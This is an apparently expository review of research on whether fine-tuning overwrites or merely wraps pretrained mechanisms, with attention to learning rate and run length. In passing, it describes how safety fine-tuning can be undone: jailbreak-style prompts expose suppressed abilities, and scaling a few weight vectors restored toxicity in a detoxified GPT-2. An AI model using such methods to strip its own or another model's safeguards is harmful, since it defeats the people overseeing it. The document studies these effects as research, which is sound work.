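# How learning rate and training length decide whether fine-tuning preserves pretrained mechanisms

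## How fine-tuning moves a model's weights and how preservation is tested

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training the resulting base model on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers or worked mathematics. The model usually gets better at the new material and often gets worse at something else. Researchers call that loss forgetting, and they disagree about its cause. The new training may have overwritten the mechanism behind the old ability, meaning the particular internal components and connections that produced it, or the mechanism may still be in place. Most accounts of which one happens focus on two settings that every developer has to choose, the learning rate and the length of the training run.

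### Steps, rates and schedules

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them. The model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a formula combines its errors into a single number, the loss. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the learning rate as a multiplier that controls how much each step raises or lowers each weight.

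A step is one update of the model's weights. The batch size is the amount of data used in each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset, so 128,000 examples in batches of 128 make 1,000 steps per epoch. Training length is measured in either steps or epochs, and the conversion between them depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps in an epoch.

The learning rate seldom stays fixed. During warm-up it climbs in a straight line from zero to its peak, which keeps the first, poorly calibrated updates small. Cosine decay then lowers it along half a cosine wave. If p runs from 0 at the end of warm-up to 1 at the end of training, the rate is

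η(p) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

When the floor η_min is zero, the average learning rate over the decay is half the peak. Papers normally quote the peak, so two runs "at 10⁻⁵" can update the weights by quite different amounts. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) held the rate constant after warm-up in their comparisons to rule out this confusion.

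*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives an example of settings used in practice. The learning rate for pretraining the seven-billion-parameter model peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ after 2,000 warm-up steps. Pretraining covered 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or some 1.4 million steps. The fine-tuning that produced the model's instruction-following version used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and covered 3.4 billion tokens in batches of a million, or a few thousand steps. Fine-tuning therefore took hundreds of times fewer steps than pretraining, but its learning rate was only about four times lower than the pretraining peak.

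Olmo 3's fine-tuning learning rate is not especially low. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, the work behind much of the present debate, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used only fine-tuning rates that were often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. Their findings may not carry over to rates like Olmo 3's. There is also no single customary rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a search over fine-tuning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, a two-thousandfold range, for one epoch each.

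### How far the weights can move

Write θ for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. A step of plain gradient descent is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ. Over a whole run the steps add up, and the straight-line distance from start to finish cannot exceed the length of the path:

‖θ_end − θ_start‖ ≤ Σₜ ηₜ ‖gₜ‖

The bound therefore depends on both learning rate and training length, and a high rate for a short time can permit the same displacement as a low rate for a long time. Its limitation is that it also depends on the size of the gradients, which differs between models and changes during a run.

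Most language models train with Adam or one of its descendants, which largely remove the step's dependence on gradient size. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by η · m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, m and √v both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. The ratio rarely exceeds 1 in size, so each weight usually moves by at most about the learning rate per step. An exception is a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step and then jumps, which can move about 3.2 times the learning rate with the usual settings.

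Over 10,000 steps it comes out as follows, next to two more realistic figures.

| Peak learning rate | Ceiling per weight (every step full-sized, all one way) | The same with cosine decay to zero | Constant rate, steps of random sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Many language models begin pretraining with weights scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A ceiling of 0.01 is half that standard deviation, while a ceiling of 1 is fifty times as large and would in principle allow fine-tuning to replace the whole network.

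In practice, weights move much less than this ceiling allows, and learning rate decay is the smallest part of the reason. Adam's steps are also shorter than the ceiling assumes. *AdaMuon* (2025), which describes a rival optimiser, puts the typical size of an Adam update at about 0.2 times the learning rate. Kingma and Ba explained that when gradients are noisy, positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, so the ratio m/√v shrinks, and more so as training nears an optimum.

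The larger reduction in displacement comes from steps that cancel one another. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, distinguish two regimes. Under a steady gradient, a weight keeps moving in the same direction and its displacement grows as η × steps. Under noise, the direction fluctuates and displacement grows only as η × √steps. They fine-tuned small transformers at three learning rates for up to ten million steps, and late in the runs the distance from the pretrained weights grew roughly with the square root of the step count. Covering the same distance at a tenth of the learning rate therefore takes ten times as many steps under a steady gradient and a hundred times as many under noise.

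Measurements on larger models also show that the net movement is small. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative weight change, where zero means identical weights, of 0.0035 and 0.0094 for two Qwen2.5 models after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and about 0.0014 for both after reinforcement learning (training on rewards). Supervised fine-tuning still changes most weights, typically leaving only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged, according to *The Path Not Taken* (2025). That count depends on the number format, because the 16-bit format common in this work cannot hold very fine differences. Near 0.02, its neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so a smaller change can be lost to rounding when a program saves the weight.

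The ceiling leaves out weight decay, which many recipes add to Adam and which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. More importantly, it limits how far the weights move, not how much the model's behaviour changes. Tiny changes to billions of weights can add up by pushing an output in the same direction, and a short move does more harm where the loss curves steeply around the current weights (sharpness). A longer move in a harmless direction may do no damage. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a change in a model's parameters need not mean it has forgotten anything. Testing whether a mechanism survived therefore requires examining the mechanism itself.

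### Lost behaviour and lost mechanisms

Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French text and then fine-tuned it on English alone, after which it stopped writing French. Several different changes inside the model could have caused this.

The French mechanism might be intact but unused, because the model now routes every prompt to English. Or it might be intact and still running, with a late component suppressing French words before they reach the output. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change that alters a mechanism's output without changing the mechanism itself. In their counting experiments, a wrapper could be as simple as adding a constant to an old count. Finally, the mechanism might be gone, with its weights now doing something else, so the model would have to learn French again.

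An unused or wrapped ability should come back with little effort, while an overwritten one should not. Easy recovery helps a developer whose chatbot has lost its arithmetic, but it is a risk for one who fine-tuned a model to stop it giving dangerous instructions. Jain and colleagues warn that later training on a seemingly unrelated task can accidentally remove a safety wrapper.

Real networks don't always fit these categories neatly. A mechanism can be half damaged, or work on common inputs and fail on rare ones. Jain and colleagues say a model has a capability if, for every input in the capability's domain, a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, regardless of the model's final output. They describe this definition as idealised.

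### The tests and their weaknesses

The easiest test is to measure task accuracy, or loss, on material the model handled before fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a much higher loss on data outside the fine-tuning task. This test measures what users will notice, but it doesn't show whether a mechanism is unused, wrapped or overwritten.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether they still contain some piece of information. Its main weakness is that it can detect information that the model doesn't use. It can also learn the task by itself from whatever the activations contain. In their experiments on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues guarded against this by training the probe only on sentences built from rules that fine-tuning had kept, and testing it on sentences containing rules that fine-tuning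 had dropped. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both kinds of sentence in the same way.

In a pruning test, the experimenter deletes a few neurons or weights, chosen because removing them helps the old task, and checks whether the old ability returns. If it does, the natural explanation is that a wrapper was suppressing it. A failure is only weak evidence that the ability is gone, because the wrapper may be spread over more components than the search removed. A search through enough combinations might also create the ability rather than uncover it.

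Attention maps show which earlier tokens a transformer draws on at each position. If a fine-tuned model attends to the same tokens as before, part of the old computation has probably survived. But how the model processes information from those tokens can change even if the map doesn't. Jain and colleagues used maps mainly for models compiled from a known program, whose attention patterns are unusually easy to read.

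Circuit comparison is meant to be more complete. Researchers identify the components and connections responsible for an ability in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, then measure the overlap. The measured overlap depends on the search method and on the threshold for counting a component as important. Two circuits can also have the same parts but compute different things.

Representation similarity compares whole layers rather than individual mechanisms. Rofin and colleagues find the main directions along which a layer's activations vary in the base model and in the fine-tuned one, then average the angles between the two sets. An average of zero means that the two models use the same directions, and they call a growing angle feature drift. They also tried a more common measure, centred kernel alignment, but found it too noisy to track during fine-tuning. Because such measures average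 over a layer, a mechanism that occupies a few directions could disappear without changing the result much. A layer can also rotate harmlessly if the layers after it adjust.

Reverse fine-tuning, which Jain and colleagues proposed, retrains the fine-tuned model on its original task and counts the steps until the ability returns. A quick return suggests that the mechanism survived fine-tuning, but it could also mean that the task is easy to learn, so the count should be compared with that of a model that never had the ability. A slow return does not necessarily mean that the mechanism is gone. Luo and colleagues found that relearning took longer as fine-tuning continued, even though they could still recover the old information almost perfectly with a probe. The additional fine-tuning had suppressed the old outputs further, and retraining had to undo that first.

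Because each tool has known pitfalls, Jain and colleagues ran several on every experiment. Few later studies do the same, which may explain some of the disagreement in this field, because a study that measures accuracy and one that uses probes can report opposite results on the same model.

### Where the views part

Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying mechanisms and mostly adds wrappers to them. The opposing view is that these mechanisms survive only gentle fine-tuning, and that high learning rates or long runs overwrite them. Rofin and colleagues argue that even among runs that reach the same training loss, higher learning rates cause more feature drift and more forgetting. A fourth position emphasizes the model's spare capacity, the data and how the model was pretrained instead. For example, Marek and Cho (2026) find in *Forgetting in Language Models*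 that a model pretrained close to saturation cannot take in new information without overwriting old knowledge.

These can all be true of different models. Researchers disagree about how long a mechanism outlasts the behaviour it produced, and whether quick recovery of that behaviour is good evidence that the mechanism survived. They also disagree about whether a low learning rate itself protects mechanisms or does so only by moving the weights less, and whether any choice of learning rate and training length can preserve mechanisms in a model with no spare capacity.

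## The case that fine-tuning leaves pretrained mechanisms in place

The idea that fine-tuning mostly wraps old mechanisms comes from a paper that Jain and colleagues released in November 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024. By then, users had found prompts that got chatbots to give answers they had been trained to refuse, which is known as jailbreaking. This suggested that the models still had the unwanted abilities. But nobody had a full list of a large model's abilities or training data, so it was hard to tell whether any particular ability had survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues therefore did most of their work on tiny models whose abilities they had chosen.

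### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Their definition of a capability divides each input into a part that identifies the task and a part that holds the data. In a request to count the a's in a string, the instruction identifies the task and the string is the data. The capability is a function f that maps data to correct answers within a particular domain. An 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits, and a language model may classify sentiment correctly in one language but not in another.

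Fine-tuning can build on an old capability f by adding a step g, so that the model computes g(f(data)). Suppose the result is correct on every example in the fine-tuning dataset. Jain and colleagues call f strongly relevant if the result is also correct on every other input the task could produce, and weakly relevant if it isn't.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has to continue a film review in the same tone. Recognising the sentiment of the text is strongly relevant, because it works for any review. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant. It often works, because such words usually go with a bad review, but it fails on a review that begins by calling the film "definitely not bad".

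A wrapper is the step g in the weakly relevant case. Jain and colleagues could often trace it to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model.

The definitions assume that the pretrained model already has some capability relevant to the new task, because a model trained on a huge body of text will rarely lack one. The account doesn't predict what fine-tuning will do to the model's existing mechanisms if the task needs a computation unlike any of them.

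### Two models that count letters

The first model came from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Jain and colleagues compiled a program that counts the a's in a string, then fine-tuned the resulting three-block model for 10,000 steps to count b's instead. Since they wrote the program, they knew exactly which attention pattern did the counting. Compiled weights are nearly all zero, which made training unstable, so they had to add a little random noise to the weights and use gradient descent with momentum instead of an Adam-style optimiser. As a result, the learning rates in these runs (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹) are not comparable with those language-model developers report.

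Their other model learned its abilities by training, as real models do. It was a transformer with about three million parameters and six blocks, trained on data from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that expands a starting symbol, one random choice at a time, into a string of letters. Each training sample began with symbols that named a task and a letter, followed by 250 letters from the grammar and then the answer. The five kinds of task included counting a given letter over the last 40 positions and finding where a letter occurred for the sixth time. Pretraining ran for up to 200,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 10⁻³. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, with 96 strings in each batch, only on counting b's.

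The experimenters varied how often the model counted b's during pretraining and how often the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. In the main experiments, counting b's made up 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the pretraining counting samples. At 0.1%, the model could count a's perfectly but could hardly count b's, so it had only its a-counter to build on. At 30%, it could already count b's before fine-tuning. The shortcut was that the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's, which was true of none, half, 80% or all of the fine-tuning strings.

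A ten-letter string shows how the shortcut works:

b a c b c a b c c c

It contains two a's and three b's. The old capability gives f = 2, and a wrapper that adds one gives 3, which is correct. If every training string has this property, "count the a's, then add one" solves the whole training set, and the model never needs to count a b. Now take a string without the correlation:

b a c a c a a c c c

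It has four a's and one b. The same rule gives 5, and the correct answer is 1.

In the experiments, when b's had been rare in pretraining and every fine-tuning string contained the shortcut, the model fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate was right on 99.9% of strings with the shortcut and on none without it. Its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 2.3%. On the wrapper account, the model had neither learned to count b's nor forgotten how to count a's, though someone who saw only the 99.9% and 2.3% figures would conclude that it had done both.

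The paper describes its two main fine-tuning learning rates inconsistently. The main text gives them as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, while the appendix gives 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. With warm-up and cosine decay from a peak of 10⁻³, the average pretraining rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the main text's fractions imply rates about five times higher than the appendix's. The results tables use the appendix's figures, so the actual rates were probably 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

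### What the tests found in the counting models

Jain and colleagues looked for a wrapper by searching for neurons whose removal would help the model count a's again. They multiplied each neuron's weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would fall if those weights were set to zero. They then deleted the neurons with the highest scores. After fine-tuning at the lower rate on data with the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability. A model of this shape has roughly ten thousand neurons, as they use the term (rows of a weight matrix).

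As accuracy at counting a's rose, accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell, as one would expect if those few neurons were doing the adding. The effect was even starker in the compiled model, where removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%, though only when the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. Jain and colleagues also checked that the pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it had not scored well by repeating one common number. It also seems unlikely that deleting 15 neurons could have created the ability to count letters.

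Probing also suggested that the pretrained mechanism survived. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, a linear classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's activations, and its accuracy rose from block to block much as it did in the pretrained model. The test strings did not contain the shortcut, so the probe could not have relied on subtracting one from the number of b's. Its accuracy dropped clearly only at the higher rate with weak relevance. In the compiled model, attention maps showed that the counting head still attended to a's after fine-tuning at a low rate. A larger rate changed this pattern, but only when the shortcut was absent and the model had to get the answer another way.

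Reverse fine-tuning gave more mixed results. Jain and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's and compared them with a control model that had first learned to count b's and then had to learn a's. With strong relevance, the fine-tuned models recovered the old ability in about 100 to 1,000 steps. With weak relevance, they took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the control.

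That last margin is small, even though weak relevance is where the wrapper account is supposed to apply, with a complete a-counter underneath a small, removable addition. If deleting 15 neurons can expose the counter, it's odd that retraining should take two-thirds as many steps as training a model that never had one.

The small difference in steps probably understates the difference in how far the weights had to move, because the control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, while the fine-tuned models recovered even at the lower one. The control was also a demanding comparison, since it could already count and only had to switch letters. Even so, recovering slightly faster than this control is much weaker evidence that the pretrained mechanism survived than the pruning result is, and the case for wrappers in this setting rests mainly on pruning and probes.

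Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the old capability on purpose. They trained the model to give the number of b's when prompted for the number of a's, which is closer to what a developer does when training a chatbot not to reveal something. Reverse fine-tuning restored the a-count about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and more quickly than training from scratch. Probes could again read the old count in most settings.

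Another experiment, which imitated jailbreaking, is perhaps the most convincing because it recovered the original ability without further changes to the fine-tuned model. Three task symbols could now request the counting task. In pretraining, the first symbol appeared with all the letters and the other two only with a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b's when given the first symbol. Afterward, the model failed when they used that symbol to request a count of a's. When they used either of the other symbols, it counted the a's perfectly, provided b's had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to the first symbol without removing its ability to count a's. Probes even found the number of a's in the middle layers when the input used the first symbol and the model answered incorrectly.

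### Stories without twists

Counting letters is very different from writing English, so Jain and colleagues repeated some of the tests on 91-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists its features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. After pretraining, a model could write a coherent story that followed such an instruction. They then fine-tuned it to stop it from writing twists.

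The experiment used three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first was the original collection with every twist story removed. The second also added the word "Twist" to the instructions for stories without a twist, which trained the model to ignore the request. The third relabelled a different feature, foreshadowing, as a twist. Each model was then trained only on twist stories. The control had seen no twist stories in pretraining, so it had to learn to write them from scratch. A separate classifier, about 92% accurate, judged whether the generated stories contained a twist.

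| Fine-tuning data | Rate | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists filtered out | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered, false "Twist" requests added | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered, foreshadowing relabelled | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Twists filtered out | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtered, false "Twist" requests added | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
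| Filtered, foreshadowing relabelled | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Every fine-tuned model was ahead of the control after 30 steps and after 300, but most had started ahead. Filtering at the lower rate left a model that still wrote twists 69% of the time, so it had little to recover. Only the false requests brought the figure down to the control's 12%, so the two rows for false requests are the fair comparison. Those models reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps, while the control reached 31%.

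Even that comparison is weaker than it looks. All but one of the percentages in the table match a whole number of stories out of sixteen, which suggests that each is based on about sixteen stories. If so, 44% and 31% differ by only two stories. A sample that small would also explain how one model could go from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%.

The loss on twist stories is better evidence, since it averages over every token and does not depend on the classifier. It dropped sharply in the fine-tuned models within 30 to 300 steps and ended at a level the control never reached. Probes could also still distinguish stories with a twist from stories without one. Fine-tuning removed hardly any of this information at the lower learning rate and only a little more at the higher one. However, the probes measured whether the model could recognise a twist, which is easier than writing one.

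### Early support from language models

In early 2024, two groups reported similar patterns in real language models, though small and old ones by today's standards. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt placed one object in each of seven boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and then asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B scored 66%, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

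Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes. Liu and Low (*Goat*, 2023) trained one of them, Goat-7B, on about a million computer-generated arithmetic problems. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Prakash and colleagues trained the other on the same data without LoRA. A third model, Vicuna-7B, was fine-tuned on conversations shared by users and scored 67%.

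The circuit found for the task in the base model consisted of 72 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. With the output of every other head replaced by its average, the base model still scored 66%. The same 72 heads recovered 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, 89% of Goat's and 88% of the other arithmetic model's. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost nothing.

The heads also seemed to have the same functions as before fine-tuning. Some located the correct box, some passed that position along, and some used it to retrieve the object. Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the object-retrieving heads from a fine-tuned model into the base model as it processed the same prompt. The base model's accuracy rose to match the fine-tuned model's. This could work only if the two models still encoded the information in much the same way, which would be unlikely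 if fine-tuning had built a new mechanism.

The circuit did change, however. A new search in each arithmetic model found 175 heads, including 121 that were not in the original circuit. Only 54 of the original 72 remained, a loss of one quarter. Some of the growth may come from the method, because the search kept 200 candidates in the fine-tuned models and only 90 in the base model before trimming. Consistent with this, when Prakash and colleagues tested Goat's larger circuit in the base model, it scored 77%, better than the whole base model, so at least some of the added heads must have been useful for the task before any fine-tuning.

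Prakash and colleagues studied an ability that fine-tuning improved, so their result resembles strong relevance and provides little evidence about abilities that fine-tuning damages. They also give no learning rate or run length for any of the three fine-tuned models, so we can't tell how gentle the training was.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. DPO shows a model pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, while holding the model close to its starting point. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with four pairs in each batch, and stopped after about 6,000 pairs, or some 1,500 updates. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

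Before this training, Lee and colleagues had found vectors in the model's weights that promote toxic words when active. The training hardly changed these vectors, but they were active less often. Many small changes across the earlier layers had added up to an offset that moved the model's internal state away from the region that activates the toxic vectors. To reverse the effect, they enlarged that region by multiplying seven of the model's trigger vectors by ten. Toxicity rose back to 0.458 without retraining.

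The change DPO made to GPT-2 was more a bypass than a wrapper. It was spread thinly over many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues had found small changes concentrated in a few places, often late in the model. Lee and colleagues conjectured that the change was spread out because part of DPO keeps the model near its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such restraint and can make larger, more local changes. In both cases, the old mechanism was still there after the behaviour had mostly gone.

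The optimiser in this experiment, RMSProp, scales its steps much as Adam does, so 1,500 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could move each weight by only about 0.0015. Training that light had almost no chance of overwriting the toxic vectors, yet it was enough to cut toxicity by more than half.

### A finding with a condition built in

Jain and colleagues, whose paper started the argument, used the term fine-tuning only for training at learning rates well below those of pretraining. Their claim that fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities therefore covers only training at these low rates, and a critic could fairly ask whether their definition assumes part of the conclusion. The abstract omits this condition, and the finding is easy to repeat without it.

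At the lower rate, with decay, 10,000 steps could move a weight by at most about 0.005, yet accuracy on the old task collapsed almost completely. The low rate did not protect the behaviour, so the finding that it protected the mechanism is not circular and rests on the pruning and probing results. The restriction to low rates also had a practical basis, as Jain and colleagues pointed out that developers widely used them, for example when training models to follow instructions.

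But many developers, including Olmo 3's, fine-tune at higher learning rates. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the evidence for preserved mechanisms also weakened as the rate rose. The probes lost accuracy at 10⁻⁵ when relevance was weak, and the old count could not be recovered from the compiled model at the highest rate. The experiments therefore establish that a model can stop showing an ability while keeping the mechanism behind it. The claim that fine-tuning rarely alters such mechanisms is harder to defend, because how often it does so depends on the rates developers use. It may also depend on how long they train, and every fine-tuning run in the counting experiments ended at 10,000 steps.

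## The case that high learning rates and long runs overwrite mechanisms

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite mechanisms comes from a paper by Jain and colleagues, which argued that it rarely does. Besides the two learning rates in their main experiments, they tried a higher one, 10⁻⁴, on their grammar-trained models. Their appendix reports accuracy at each rate after 1,000 and 10,000 steps, with the starting model and the data held fixed.

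### Learning rate and step count together

The figures below are for a model pretrained for 50,000 steps, with counting b's making up 30% of the counting samples. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count b's on strings without the shortcut.

| Peak learning rate | Counting a's after 1,000 steps | Counting a's after 10,000 steps | Counting b's after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 87.7% | 10.1% | 100% |
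| 10⁻⁵ | 99.6% | 73.7% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model already counted b's correctly 99.7% of the time, so it had almost nothing left to learn. It still stopped counting a's at the highest learning rate, and gaining a new ability can't explain that loss. Ten thousand steps at 10⁻⁶ didn't lower its accuracy at counting a's, and a thousand steps at 10⁻⁴ lowered it by about 12 points. Accuracy collapsed only when the highest rate was combined with the full run.

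The two middle columns are not a clean test of training length, because they probably differ in learning rate too. Warm-up took the first 2,000 of the 10,000 steps, and the 1,000-step figures are probably checkpoints from the same runs. If so, the learning rate had reached only half its peak by step 1,000, and the model in the top row had not yet trained above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

One way around this is to add up the learning rates over all the steps. The sum roughly limits how far an Adam-style optimiser can move a weight. It is 250 times the peak rate for the first 1,000 steps and about 5,000 times the peak for the whole run. As the sum grows from 0.00025 to 0.5, the six accuracies at counting a's are 99.8%, 99.6%, 99.6%, 87.7%, 73.7% and 10.1%, never rising. The table therefore fits the simple idea that damage depends on how far the weights can move, whether because of a high rate or a long run.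 Six results can't rule out a further effect of the rate itself, but they can be explained without one.

The pattern also held for another pretraining task, finding where a letter occurs for the sixth time. The comparable model began at 88.6% on the old letter. After 10,000 steps, it scored 2.3% at the highest learning rate, 64.0% at the middle one and 87.0% at the lowest.

Longer pretraining made the counting model more robust at the middle rate, 10⁻⁵. With 200,000 steps of pretraining instead of 50,000, it still counted a's correctly 97.5% of the time after the full run, though at 10⁻⁴ it fell to 14.7%. When b's had made up 10% of the counting samples, the higher rate unexpectedly did less damage: the longer-pretrained model kept 92.6% of its accuracy on a's at 10⁻⁴ and only 85.3% at 10⁻⁵. On the sixth-occurrence task, the corresponding model dropped from 99.2% to zero at 10⁻⁴. The tables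 show no spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to know whether the 92.6% is a fluke.

How well a low rate protected the old ability also depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. When b's had made up only 0.1% of the counting samples, the old ability was only weakly relevant to the new task. With the shorter pretraining, this model still counted a's correctly 94.1% of the time after 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁶, but only 18.6% of the time after 10,000 steps. The model in the table had lost 0.2 points at the same rate and run length. When every fine-tuning string contained the shortcut, accuracy fell to 8.9% by step 1,000.

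Even this doesn't hold for every task. On the sixth-occurrence task, a weakly relevant model with the longer pretraining still scored 80.4% on the old letter after 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁶. So these tables support a tendency for higher rates and longer runs to do more damage to behaviour, but they don't identify a rate that is safe for all tasks, even within one small architecture.

### Whether the old counter survived

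The a-counter might still be there even though accuracy fell to 10%. A model that always gave the number of b's, whichever letter the prompt named, would get the number of a's wrong on every string with exactly one more b than a. On other strings, it would be right only when the two numbers happened to match. The model in the top row of the table scored 0% on the first kind of string and 10.1% on the second, which is what one would expect if its answers no longer depended on the letter in the prompt.

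Retraining suggests that much of the pretrained mechanism survived. After fine-tuning at 10⁻⁴, Jain and colleagues trained the models to count a's again, and the ability came back whatever the proportion of shortcut strings had been. It came back even when they retrained at 10⁻⁶. At a hundredth of the learning rate, an equally long run can move a weight at most a hundredth as far. Unless fine-tuning had moved the weights only a small fraction of the distance it could have, retraining can't have returned them to where they started, so some of the old mechanism was probably still available.

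Probes and pruning gave less favourable results. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the number of a's was harder to read from the model's activations with a linear probe, especially when relevance was weak. In the weakly relevant models, deleting a few neurons at 10⁻⁶ exposed the old ability whatever the fine-tuning data had been. At 10⁻⁵, this worked only on strings with the shortcut, though not all the training data had to contain it. At 10⁻⁴, it worked only if every fine-tuning string had contained the shortcut. As the learning rate rose, fine-tuning became steadily less likely to produce a wrapper that pruning could remove.

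The shortcut helps explain this, because when it appears in every string, the old counter is under little pressure to change. Without it, the model has to learn to count b's, and a high learning rate makes that possible. Among the weakly relevant models with 50,000 steps of pretraining, the one fine-tuned at 10⁻⁴ could count b's 98.9% of the time after 1,000 steps, while the one fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶ did so 49.1% of the time after 10,000.

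This weakens the case for low learning rates as much as it supports the case against high ones. The runs with the lowest rates may have preserved the old counter partly because the model failed to learn the new task, which is of little use to a developer who wants it to learn something. The strongly relevant model in the table avoids this problem because it could count b's almost perfectly at every rate, but it could already do so from the start.

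Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in the behaviour of the children's-story models, where higher learning rates caused a larger rise in loss on stories with twists and a larger drop in the models' tendency to write them.

### Two compiled programs with different limits

The clearest example of overwriting comes from the compiled models. Besides the letter counter, Jain and colleagues compiled a program that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, with letters ranked by alphabetical order. Its first block compares the letters to sort them, and its third block reads out the letter in fifth place. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to return the letter at a different rank. In principle, the model could keep the sorting step and change only the reading step.

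The results below come from runs of 10,000 steps without the shortcut. The columns on attention and sorting summarise what Jain and colleagues concluded from attention maps.

| Peak learning rate | Counting a's (old task) | Counting b's (new task) | Attention to a's | Finding the new place | Sorting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.0% | 100% | distorted | 99.3% | distorted |
| 10⁻² | 0.0% | 98.8% | kept | 52.6% | distorted |
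| 10⁻³ | 25.7% | 27.2% | kept | 28.5% | distorted |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10.6% | 28.7% | kept | 91.1% | kept |

The two counting models in the top rows behave almost identically, counting b's but not a's. But the model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻² had learned to attend to b's while still attending to a's, and retraining it at 10⁻⁴ restored the old attention pattern. In the model fine-tuned at 10⁻¹, the old pattern was gone, and retraining at 10⁻³, ten times the rate that had worked for the other model, didn't bring it back.

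This result has some problems. The evidence for failure after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹ comes from attention maps, which Jain and colleagues checked on only three example strings. Recovery after 10⁻² was also less reliable than their summary suggests. At the lowest retraining rate, accuracy at counting a's returned to above 95% when none or all of the fine-tuning strings had contained the shortcut, but apparently stayed below 30% when 20% to 60% had. And when every string contained the shortcut, the model still attended to a's after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹. So whether fine-tuning at 10⁻¹ destroyed the counting pattern depended on the dataset.

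The sorting program was much more fragile. Only the lowest rate left its sorting step intact, and the model trained at that rate did well on the new task, as one would expect if it had changed only the reading step. The two middle rates damaged the sort and produced poor scores. Jain and colleagues blame the damage for those scores, which seems right, but it doesn't explain the 99.3% at 10⁻¹, where the model had presumably found another way to do the task.

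The counter's attention pattern survived a learning rate of 10⁻², while the sorting step didn't survive 10⁻³. Both programs were three-block transformers with one attention head per block, trained with the same optimiser, batch size and number of steps. The learning rate above which fine-tuning overwrites a mechanism therefore seems to depend on the mechanism and the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a single general threshold.

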